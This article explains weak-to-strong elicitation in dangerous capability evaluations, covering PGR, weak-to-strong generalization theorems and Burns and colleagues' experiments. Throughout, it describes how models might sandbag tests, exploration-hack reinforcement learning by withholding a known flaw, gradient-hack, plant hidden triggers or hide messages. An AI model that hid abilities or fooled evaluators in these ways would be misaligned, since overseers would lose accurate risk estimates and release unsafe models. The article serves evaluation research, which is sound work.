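# Weak-to-strong elicitation in dangerous capability evaluations

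## Testing for a dangerous ability when good supervision is scarce

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out, or help someone carry out, a seriously harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. The test may be a set of questions about laboratory procedure, or a simulated company network that the model has to penetrate without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, companies and governments rely partly on such tests when making decisions about releasing a model, and 12 companies published or updated a framework for managing these risks in 2025.

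If a test score overstates a model's dangerous ability, the developer adds safeguards that the model did not need, or delays its release, and users lose something. If the score is too low, a dangerous model is released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that users and third parties then do not know about the risk. This second mistake is much harder to undo, especially when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), because nobody can recall them. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Scores are sometimes too high, since a model may have memorised the solutions, and good test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. But a developer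 who wants to leave a safeguard off has to worry about a score that is too low.

A raw test score is therefore not enough to clear a model, because it is only a lower bound, showing that the model can do at least this well. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound, that is, a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a given deployment. The testers choose the measure of risk, build a stand-in task that resembles the harmful one, push the model to do as well as it can on the stand-in, and extrapolate from the result. Pushing the model is meant to close the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

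### Exhibiting an ability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. A capability is hidden from a tester if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester does not know that prompt.

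It is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because even after a hundred prompts fail, the next one might succeed. A single successful prompt is enough to show that the ability is present. *The Elicitation Game*, an ICML 2025 paper, mentions many cases in which people drew latent abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release.

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show an ability it already has. The procedures that need fewer resources leave the model's weights unchanged. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, tools such as a command line, selecting the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through repeated rounds of work and correction. Fine-tuning changes the weights through additional training. Under one developer's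 safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), fine-tuning on the capability being tested counts as elicitation, and testers should match the resources of the attackers they have in mind.

Fine-tuning blurs the line, though, because enough of it will teach a model things it could not do before. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers abilities that someone could reach through prompts, or that a misaligned model could use by itself, and leaves out those that a little fine-tuning would add. That is too narrow for a model whose weights are public or stolen. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for autonomous abilities, aims in its guidelines for a score that includes whatever a plausible amount of further improvement would bring within reach. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune, it argues, and the users of a popular model will try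 many prompts and tools. (METR calls these guidelines informed guesses, which it had not yet tried out in a full evaluation.)

Scarce supervision makes a jump in score easier to interpret. Three worked examples cannot contain much microbiology, so if a model's score jumps after training on them, the model probably had most of the ability already.

### Innocent failure and sandbagging

Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below its real ability because the testers did not bring that ability out. Much of it has mundane causes. METR calls failures "spurious" when they result from problems such as a refusal on ethical grounds, a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or an answer that the model submits unchecked with most of its budget unspent. These failures can change a score substantially, but small repairs remove them. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical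 concept, has no obvious fix. METR advises repairing spurious failures even during the final test, and counting real ones after an honest attempt to train them away on practice tasks.

Models also score lower when they are allowed fewer tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), as AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed in mid-2026. The institute varied the number of tokens that models could use on each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person around 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance on tasks that take around four hours. No model could finish a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Other elicitation choices can have effects this large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe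 AI abilities, cites a 2024 METR result in which changing the elicitation method mattered much more, on certain tasks, than changing the model version.

Sandbagging is a model's underperformance on a test, either deliberately or because of its training. This section concerns models that hide a dangerous ability and so avoid restrictions on their deployment. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from sandbagging on safety work, such as checking code for security holes. A model's own strategy is only one possible cause. Taylor and colleagues add three others: training that was meant to erase a dangerous ability but only hid it, training against refusals that removes open refusals but leaves quiet underperformance, and a dishonest developer who wants the model to fail. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this last possibility to Volkswagen's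 concealment of its cars' emissions.

In its essay, Redwood judged the models of the time too weak for targeted sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues are more concerned. They report that by late 2025 frontier models could notice they were being tested, imitate a weaker system's results, and scheme in scenarios that researchers had built for that purpose. These are prerequisites for strategic sandbagging. They don't show that a model has hidden a dangerous ability of its own accord, but they make it unwise to assume that models never fail deliberately.

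The remedy for underperformance depends on its cause. If a model is reluctant to do harmful tasks in general, a developer can probably remove the reluctance by mixing some of those tasks into its ordinary training. Sandbagging, however, may be limited to the few tasks that matter most. Ordinary training would then have no effect on it, and testers would need on-distribution training, which means fine-tuning on examples of the same task that the evaluation measures. A tester who only wants an accurate score doesn't need to identify the cause, provided the elicitation removes both reluctance and sandbagging.

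### Two ways to train, and what each requires

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce example answers to given prompts. Training adjusts the weights to raise *p*, the probability the model gives to each token of the example answer, by minimizing the sum of −log *p* over the whole answer. When there are few examples, training goes through them many times. The quality of the answers limits SFT, because the model is trained to copy wrong answers as much as right ones. Even correct human answers can be a poor guide, since a model that learns to work as people do may perform worse than one that follows its own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, according to Redwood's essay.

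In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether some code works. Expert iteration is one of the simplest versions. In each of 50 rounds in Greenblatt and colleagues' set-up, the model wrote one attempt at each of 640 problems, the researchers used the best 64 as SFT examples, and the retrained model began the next round. RL doesn't require anyone to know how to solve the problem, only how to recognise a solution. But if every attempt fails at the start, they all get the same score and training has nothing to favour, so it cannot reward an ability that the model never shows.

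### Why better supervision is hard to get

For school mathematics there are answer keys by the thousand. Testers of dangerous abilities have far less, partly because the people who could write the answers are few. AISI's 20-hour simulated attack gives an idea of the expense: sixteen worked demonstrations would take 320 hours, or eight weeks of one expert's full working time, for a single task. Sixteen is also the number that Taylor and colleagues allowed the investigators in their audit, to imitate a situation in which people can write only a small number of examples. (A stronger model supplied them.)

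Correct answers to hazardous questions are dangerous to write down. Verified instructions for making a weapon need guarding, and so does any model trained to reproduce them. Leaked solutions would also spoil the test, since later models might train on them, and METR tries to build tasks whose solutions are not on the public web.

The shortage of good supervision is worst in biology and chemistry. Confirming that a biological protocol works ultimately requires a laboratory experiment, which takes time, and no responsible tester would run that experiment for the most harmful protocols. Supervision is easier to get in cyber tests, because a program can often confirm within seconds that an attack on a practice machine succeeded.

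Those are also fields in which the model may know more than its testers. In AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. According to Redwood's essay, demonstrations are inadequate if no demonstrator can match what the model would do in deployment, as are grades if the graders cannot tell the model's best work from work in which it held back. Training on those grades may then teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes. People can partly compensate by taking more time, such as a week to mark what an agent produced in five minutes. That should help as long as the model is only moderately ahead.

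### Weak and partial supervision

What remains is supervision of two inferior sorts. Weak supervision means training answers or grades from a source less able than the model being trained. Partial supervision means correct answers or grades that are few, or that cover only easier or related tasks. In rough order from strongest to weakest, testers may have:

1. A few correct demonstrations of the task itself. They can apply SFT directly, and the main doubt is whether a handful of examples is enough.

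2. Correct answers on easier or related tasks. Testers train where they have an answer key and measure where they have none. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the name "easy-to-hard generalization" for the version with easy training problems and hard test problems. The method relies on the ability carrying over, which a model that sandbags only on the hard problems could prevent.

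3. Grades without demonstrations. This is the natural setting for RL, and it works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the grader notices.

4. Answers or grades from a weaker model. Anthropic did this in 2024, as Greenblatt and colleagues relate, when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test its cyber and weapons-related abilities. Burns and colleagues explain why a student might surpass such a teacher: the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so the weak one need not teach it anything and has only to indicate which task is wanted.

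5. No labels at all. Testers can still prompt the model, give it tools, or continue its training on raw text from the task. Burns and colleagues used unlabelled training of this kind to improve a strong model's grasp of a task, as an aid to weak labels.

The order is not strict, because a program that reliably checks whether an attack worked may be more useful than correct answers on a loosely related subject.

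### The unknown ceiling

To find out how well any of this works, researchers need a task whose answers they know. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included, and for comparison trained the large model on correct labels as well. The comparison run gave them the ceiling, the model's best attainable performance on the task. They then computed the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the trained model covers:

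PGR = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the trained model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the questions correctly, the trained model 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. Then PGR = (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 18/30 = 0.6. This is a respectable experimental result, since the trained model scored 18 points higher than its supervisor.

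In a real test, the testers see the 60% and the 78% but not the 90%. If their alarm threshold is 80%, they will wrongly clear the model, because someone with better elicitation could get 90% out of it. They can't detect this mistake from the two scores alone, since a score of 78% is compatible with a ceiling of 78% (PGR = 1), 90% (PGR = 0.6) or 96% (PGR = 0.5). Clearing the model is correct only if the ceiling is below 80%, which requires a PGR above 18/20, or 0.9.

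Testers could borrow a PGR from an experiment on a similar task and work backwards. A PGR of 0.6 would give 60 + 18/0.6 = 90, the right answer, but 0.8 would give 82.5. The estimate therefore depends on the borrowed PGR, which varied considerably between Burns and colleagues' tasks. Lowering the alarm threshold leaves some margin for error, but the size of that margin depends on the same guess about the PGR. Even in an experiment, the ceiling is an estimate based on what the researchers achieved with correct labels, and a better training method might have achieved more. Some researchers get around this by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so they know the level of hidden ability they are looking for.

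These methods raise two questions. The first is how much of a model's real ability they reveal when testers don't know the upper limit of that ability and the model may be holding back. The second is whether the safety benefit of better testing outweighs its capability spillover, which is the contribution that safety research makes to the general power of AI systems. AISI's 2025 protocol cites research in which elicitation raised performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and a developer can use the same techniques to build a more powerful product.

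## Theory: when training on weak supervision shows what a model can do

Testers who fine-tune a model on poor answers hope it will do better than those answers and come close to its real limit. Several theorems give conditions under which a trained model will outperform its supervisor, but they don't show how far the model still is from its limit. To judge that, testers rely on an informal argument about what training does to a model that holds back, and this argument can fail at several points.

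### How a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues expected a strong model to outperform its weak supervisor because the strong model already represents the task. For example, a large language model has been trained on many product reviews, and some of its internal features probably track whether a review is favourable. If a supervisor labels 80% of reviews correctly, those features fit the labels better than almost anything else the model has learned. Training strengthens them, and the model then classifies correctly even some reviews that the supervisor got wrong. But if the model also has features that track the supervisor's mistakes, it can fit the labels even better by using both sets of features, and it ends up reproducing those mistakes. Whether the model outperforms its supervisor therefore depends on whether the supervisor's errors are harder to imitate than its correct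 labels.

Burns and colleagues checked this with labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any mistake the supervisor made. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, and the student scored well above its labels, because random flips contain no pattern to learn. When they added random flips to the supervisor's labels, the student got back to roughly the supervisor's accuracy, in effect removing the flips but keeping the supervisor's mistakes.

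In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the question as the opinion of the person asking. The student could then imitate its supervisor by reading the prompt, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The result worries them because future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. A model that has read thousands of papers by virologists may easily imitate a virologist's errors. The researchers also suspect that their main results are somewhat too optimistic, because their models had probably seen many of the tasks, at least indirectly, in their training text.

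Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned "harder to imitate" into conditions that either hold or fail. They give every input a neighbourhood, which for a text could be all its fluent paraphrases. Their expansion condition requires wrongly labelled inputs to have plenty of rightly labelled neighbours. Let B be the wrongly labelled inputs of some class, A the rightly labelled ones, and N(U) the neighbourhood of a set U. Then any part U of B that makes up more than a share q of it must satisfy

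P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

for some constant c. A robustness condition requires the student to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one review and labels four paraphrases of it correctly. A student that treats all five alike has to disagree with one label, by being right, or with four, by being wrong. Training minimises disagreement, so it favours the right answer.

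The same labels can be useless to another student. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the supervisor labels documents containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only weighs individual words can put all its weight on those two words, match every label, and learn nothing about the unlabeled documents. A student built on a model that represents whole sentences is more accurate than the supervisor on the labeled documents and does reasonably well on the rest.

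Neither condition is easy to confirm in a hazard test. Lang and colleagues show that expansion can be checked with finite data, and they found some evidence of it in real data. But the check requires knowing which labels are wrong, and testers without an answer key don't know that. Robustness also fails when two inputs differ only in a cue that the model is being tested, and the model answers one well and the other badly.

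### A guaranteed gain, and its assumptions

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Let T be the true answer to an input (a number, in this setting), W the weak teacher's answer and S the answer of a student trained on W. Write E for the average over all inputs. The theorem is

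E[(S − T)²] ≤ E[(W − T)²] − E[(S − W)²].

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and its average squared disagreement with the trained student is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. This result is attractive because testers can measure the disagreement without knowing any true answers.

The proof is short. Since T − W = (T − S) + (S − W), squaring and averaging gives

E[(T − W)²] = E[(T − S)²] + E[(S − W)²] + 2E[(T − S)(S − W)].

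The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. The function S + t(T − S) lies a small fraction t of the way from the student S to the truth T. By assumption, the student could have learned this function, but it learned S, the closest fit to W among all the functions it could learn. So S is at least as close to W as this function is. Expanding the squared errors gives 2tE[(T − S)(S − W)] + t²E[(T − S)²] ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves 2E[(T − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0.

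The proof assumes realizability, meaning that some function the student can learn equals the truth exactly. In a hazard test, this is close to assuming what the test is meant to determine, because a model whose internal features support perfect answers about making a pathogen has the dangerous ability. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the student's best attainable error is ε, with an extra term of order √ε in the guarantee. But ε reflects the model's ceiling, which is unknown, and for a model that really can't do the task it may be so large that the guarantee is useless.

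The set of functions that the student can learn must also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds if testers train only the last linear layer of the network. Testers who want to elicit everything a model can do usually train more of the network, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, concede that the set may not be convex in most practical cases. They obtain a similar guarantee for averages of k strong models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not assume convexity. In its analysis, the gain depends on how closely the student matches a kind of average over the teachers it might have had, and very large students can come close to that average.

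The theorem's use of squared error is less of an obstacle. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's result covers the loss functions used for classification, and *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. These results fit a multiple-choice test fairly well, but they fit a simulated network attack much less well because each action in the attack changes the situation the model faces next.

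Finally, the student has to find the best fit to the teacher over all possible inputs, but real training uses a sample. In Charikar and colleagues' version for n examples, the extra error shrinks as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 1/2 for 16 examples and 1/10 for 10,000. A weak model can label 10,000 questions overnight, so this condition is practical to meet when the supervisor is a model, but not when it is an expert writing demonstrations by hand.

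Outside these assumptions, a student can do worse than its teacher. Yao and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that the student's error can be higher or lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on weak labels reduces this disagreement, so it also reduces the student's largest possible gain. They then trained GPT-2-XL on labels from the much smaller GPT-2-Base to recognise which of two replies people judged harmless. As they kept training, the larger model's accuracy fell below the smaller one's 90.95%. A tester who trains for longer to be thorough may therefore lower the score, and will have trouble noticing without an answer key.

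Even when every assumption holds, the inequality is of limited use for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It gives a lower bound on how much the student improves on its teacher, but a tester who wants to omit a safeguard needs an upper bound on what the model can do.

### From a test score to an upper bound

Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. The first, human-bounding elicitation, puts an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting the model, giving it tools or retraining it. This requires the testers' red team to have at least as much labour and skill as the attackers it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more of both than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try. No red team can match the whole machine-learning community, which will keep improving the methods available to anyone who has the weights. But a developer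 who keeps the weights secure can rerun the test as methods improve.

Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in its deployment unlocks behaviour that the test did not. Here the testers need a version of the model that performs at least as dangerously as the original would, and fine-tuning is how they try to make one. Redwood's argument that the retrained model's score is an upper bound has three premises:

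1. If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms during training.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

The argument that underperformance also appears in training is simplest when testers draw training and test questions at random from the same large pool, because any habit that affects the test should then affect training too. With a small pool, the argument can easily fail. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and a model that withholds its ability only on colluding with other AI systems. Half of all random splits put that task in the test set, so the model is never trained on it and appears unable to collude.

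If the model withheld on three of the ten tasks, and training on any one of them were enough to end the habit, it would keep the habit in only 1 split out of 12. So the withholding that survives training is narrow. Repeating the experiment with new splits doesn't help, because the testers measure a task only when they have left it out of training. They would have to train on some examples of every task and test on other examples of the same task. This is on-distribution training, and it requires good examples of the tasks for which they are hardest to get. Even then, a few examples may not be enough. If a model withholds on 1% of inputs within a task, there is an 85% chance that 16 randomly chosen examples include none of them.

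Redwood credits the researcher Fabien Roger with identifying another weakness of demonstrations. During fine-tuning the model continues text that a person or another model wrote, but during the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the difference could imitate well in training and still hold back when it recognises its own writing. Testers can make this harder by splicing human passages into the model's output at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who will supply the next word.

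The premise that the training signal penalises underperformance is least likely to hold when supervision is weak. If the supervisor is wrong on 40% of questions, a model that answers everything correctly disagrees with 40% of the labels, while a sandbagging model that copies the supervisor's answers, errors included, gets a perfect training score. The only protection is the one described above, that the supervisor's errors may be hard to imitate, but a model capable of sandbagging may also be good at imitation. A note in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* calls it dangerous to rely on weak-to-strong generalization if models are scheming.

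Correct labels do better here, but they can still miss abilities that people don't know how to demonstrate. Redwood's example is steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. A model may be much better at some of the many ways of doing this than at others, and people may not guess which.

The idea that training removes what it penalises has some intuitive support. To sandbag, a model has to reason something like "this is a test, so I should do badly", and deleting that reasoning may be the simplest way for training to improve the model's score. "Do not sandbag" is also a simple rule. Developers can remove a model's refusals with very few examples, and sandbagging may be no harder to remove.

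Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had strongly endorsed this idea in his 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?*. He ranked tests by what testers must assume in order to trust them. Without fine-tuning, they must assume the model isn't gaming the test. After RL, they must assume it doesn't steer its own exploration away from good strategies. After fine-tuning on correct examples from the same pool, they need only assume it isn't gradient hacking, which means influencing how training changes it. For example, a model might arrange to fail badly whenever its goals shift, so that shifting them doesn't improve its performance in training. Hubinger thought gradient hacking would be so difficult that such tests should remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability.

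Later evidence supports him on gradient hacking. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* draws on research into tamper resistance, which tries to make models hard to retrain so that nobody can remove their safeguards. One method, TAR, optimises the weights directly to withstand fine-tuning, and its users control both the data and the training algorithm. Several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning still undo it. A model that can influence training only through its own outputs and internal states has less control than TAR's users, so resistance should be harder for it. The post notes that tamper resistance may improve. A commenter adds that a model might use an earlier round of RL to plant a hidden trigger in itself, which SFT might not remove unless the testers knew the trigger.

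Redwood replies to Hubinger that ordinary failures, which don't require a model to understand its own training, are more worrying. There may be too few demonstrations to change the model's behaviour. Rare sandbagging may affect the average training score too little for training to remove it, which is serious if a single success among many tasks would be dangerous. A model might also learn within a single long session, for example by working on a problem for a month, and developers may have no practical way to train that ability directly.

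Hubinger and Redwood disagree less than they seem to, because Hubinger's confidence applies to tests with plenty of correct examples from the right pool, which testers of dangerous abilities usually don't have. When testers have 16 demonstrations, or labels from a weaker model, Redwood's list is the better guide to what will go wrong.

### Why reinforcement learning needs an early success

RL avoids some of these problems, but it needs an occasional success to reward. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

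1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 16, this is about 1.6%. Testers would need nearly 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing a success, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

The groups matter because of how RL assigns credit. Redwood describes the usual procedure as fine-tuning the model on its own attempts, weighted by their relative reward. In group-based RL, the comparison is with the other attempts at the same problem, so an attempt's weight is its score minus the group's average. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of 1 − 1/16 = 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16. If all 16 fail, every score is 0, the average is 0 and every weight is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. (The same happens if all 16 succeed.)

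With a thousand similar practice problems, about 16 groups would still contain a success, and training could build on those. A hazard test may have only ten tasks, which gives a 15% chance that at least one of the 160 attempts succeeds. Success is much more likely on multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing among four options gives *p* = 0.25 and 99% of groups contain a right answer.

A capable model can keep *p* low on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood gives the example of a model that noticed an unknown security flaw in Linux while training on its source code. If testers reward the model for breaking into a Linux machine and it never mentions the flaw, they have no successful attempt to reward. If it mentioned the flaw once in a million attempts, sixteen attempts at each of a thousand problems would have only a 1.6% chance of catching it.

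This is easiest when the model can identify exactly which action to avoid and would not take it by chance. It is harder when the model can't identify what works, or when good and bad attempts resemble each other, because randomness in the output will then produce some good ones. Unfortunately, hazard tests often target hidden knowledge that is easy to avoid revealing, such as a particular flaw or a missing step in a protocol.

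A few demonstrations can help RL get started. If fine-tuning on them raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.05, the chance of a success among 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 56%. The demonstrations needn't be excellent, because RL can improve on them. Redwood suggests training the suspect model on the best of many attempts by a weaker, trusted model. It also suggests letting several untrusted models explore at once and training each on whatever any of them finds. The models could then hide an ability only if all of them avoided it. Hubinger earlier proposed telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so, which requires somebody to think of the strategy first.

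### What high and low scores establish

A model that scores high on a sound test can do the task, but one that scores low may be able to do it too. A low score is more informative when testers know how good their demonstrations are. According to Redwood Research, training a model on plentiful demonstrations of the right task guarantees that it will perform at least as well as the demonstrations or as well as it can imitate them, whichever is lower. Redwood gives the example of a chess model fine-tuned on grandmasters' moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at that level to begin with, because training penalised every weak move. If it plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been superhuman all along, because training didn't reward it for playing any better.

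For the same reason, testers learn little about a model's limit from weak demonstrations. If the demonstrations are 90% correct and the trained model scores 70%, testers can reasonably argue that its ability is about 70%. But if the demonstrations are 60% correct and the model scores 60%, its ability could be anywhere from 60% upwards. A model that matches its supervisor should therefore worry testers more than one that falls well short of an excellent supervisor.

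Even training on excellent demonstrations cannot rule out hidden capabilities, because a scheming model could withhold only the methods that work for it but no person would demonstrate.

### Teaching an ability by accident

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability it didn't have. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could behave well in tests and switch to harmful behaviour when it sees the date 2024. They could train it to do this and then measure how well it does. But Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success would be little evidence of what the model could do before training. Redwood also warns that measures against exploration hacking may teach a model things it didn't know.

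Testers can reduce the risk by making the training tasks less like the test. If they train on one kind of hidden trigger and test on another, the model has less chance to memorise the answer, but a sandbagging model can more easily behave well in training and withhold its ability in the test, as with the ten tasks above. No degree of overlap between training and test removes both risks. Missing an ability is usually worse than teaching one by accident, so testers have reason to accept some accidental teaching.

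A student that beats its teacher isn't proof of a hidden ability either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and ends up at 75%. It interprets such gains as the result of complementary knowledge, meaning that each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. If their errors were independent, at least one would be right on 88% of questions. On this interpretation, part of the student's gain comes from the teacher, which learned from correct labels.

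Mathematical models extend the theory to students that start with no knowledge. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student is a network built on random features. It copies the teacher's useful components while its other components barely move from their starting values, so it doesn't inherit all of the teacher's errors. This student has greater capacity than its teacher, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes that advantage by having both fit the same kind of linear model by the same rule. The student retains only part of what the labels contain. Depending on the number of labelled examples, it may retain more of the teacher's signal than of its noise, or the reverse.

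These students are far simpler than language models. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) accepts that a gain is possible without pre-training, but argues that in large language models, pre-training is what lets the student recover the truth from noisy labels. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' explanation. Still, a gain over the teacher is not enough evidence for testers to claim that the student had an ability before the weak supervision.

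The amount of information in the supervision helps show whether training taught a model a skill or elicited one it already had. Sixteen yes-or-no labels carry at most 16 bits, far too little to teach a laboratory technique, but sixteen long worked solutions carry much more. Comparing fine-tuning with prompting also provides evidence. Burns and colleagues found that with their largest models, showing five correct examples in the prompt became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, so those models must already have had most of what they needed.

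Redwood's remark about GPT-2 suggests giving the same training to a much weaker model as a control. If the weaker model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. If only the strong model improves, it may already have had the skill, though it may instead learn faster.

How much the distinction matters depends on whom the testers are trying to bound. For human-bounding elicitation, an ability that the model picks up from a few examples should count toward the score, because an attacker with the weights can also teach it to the model. For generalization-bounding elicitation, it shouldn't count unless the model could pick it up during deployment.

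## Experiments on ordinary models

Most research on weak-to-strong elicitation builds on experiments that Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2023. They trained larger pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller ones. The largest model had taken about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. Nobody had trained the models to underperform, and the researchers could measure the larger models' ceiling on each task.

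### Results by type of task

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions, roughly balanced between the two answers. The PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors. It rose with student size and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

In chess, the student had to produce the best first move in a puzzle. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. With a given supervisor, the PGR was lower for larger students.

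The last task was reward modelling, or predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use these predictions as grades in RL. On this task, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the student and supervisor were fairly close in size.

The opposite trends in language and chess matter for dangerous capability evaluations because models are improving faster than the people who test them. If a dangerous capability resembles the language tasks, the same weak labels may work better on next year's model, but if it resembles chess, they will leave more of the model's ability unelicited each year. Chess is also the only one of these tasks in which the model had to produce an answer instead of judging one, although a single move is still very different from a network attack.

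To discourage the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. As EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with open models, explains, the simplest version is equivalent to training on a blended label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

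Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training on the weak label alone would have pulled the student down to 0.3, changing its answer from true to false.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it lowered performance on some datasets. In chess, Burns and colleagues got better results by passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size, but this helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. In reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the replies, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR. No method worked in every setting, and testers without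 an answer key would have trouble choosing one.

They would also have trouble knowing when to stop training, since Burns and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, found that too much training can lower the score. On the language tasks, PGR was about 10 percentage points higher when the stopping point was chosen using the correct answers than when it was chosen using the weak labels.

One experiment suggests a way to use a few correct labels alongside many weak ones. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal features. On the original model, the probe was right 72% of the time on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. So the weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model,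 including answers that the model did not give. Hazard testers could try the same steps, though they may have too few correct labels to train a good probe.

### Why the set-up may mislead

Burns and colleagues worry mainly that future models will easily imitate human errors, and that many of the tasks probably appeared in their models' pretraining data. Their data give some support to the first worry. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, which suggests that one model's errors are hard for another model to learn, while human errors may be easier.

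The second worry concerns abilities that no text demonstrates, such as those a model acquires through RL. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervise a newer image model pretrained without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. This is encouraging, but recognising objects in photographs is a fairly easy case. A model's skill at breaking into networks may come largely from practice in RL, while its knowledge of microbiology comes largely from text, so the language experiments are a better guide to eliciting the microbiology knowledge than the hacking skill.

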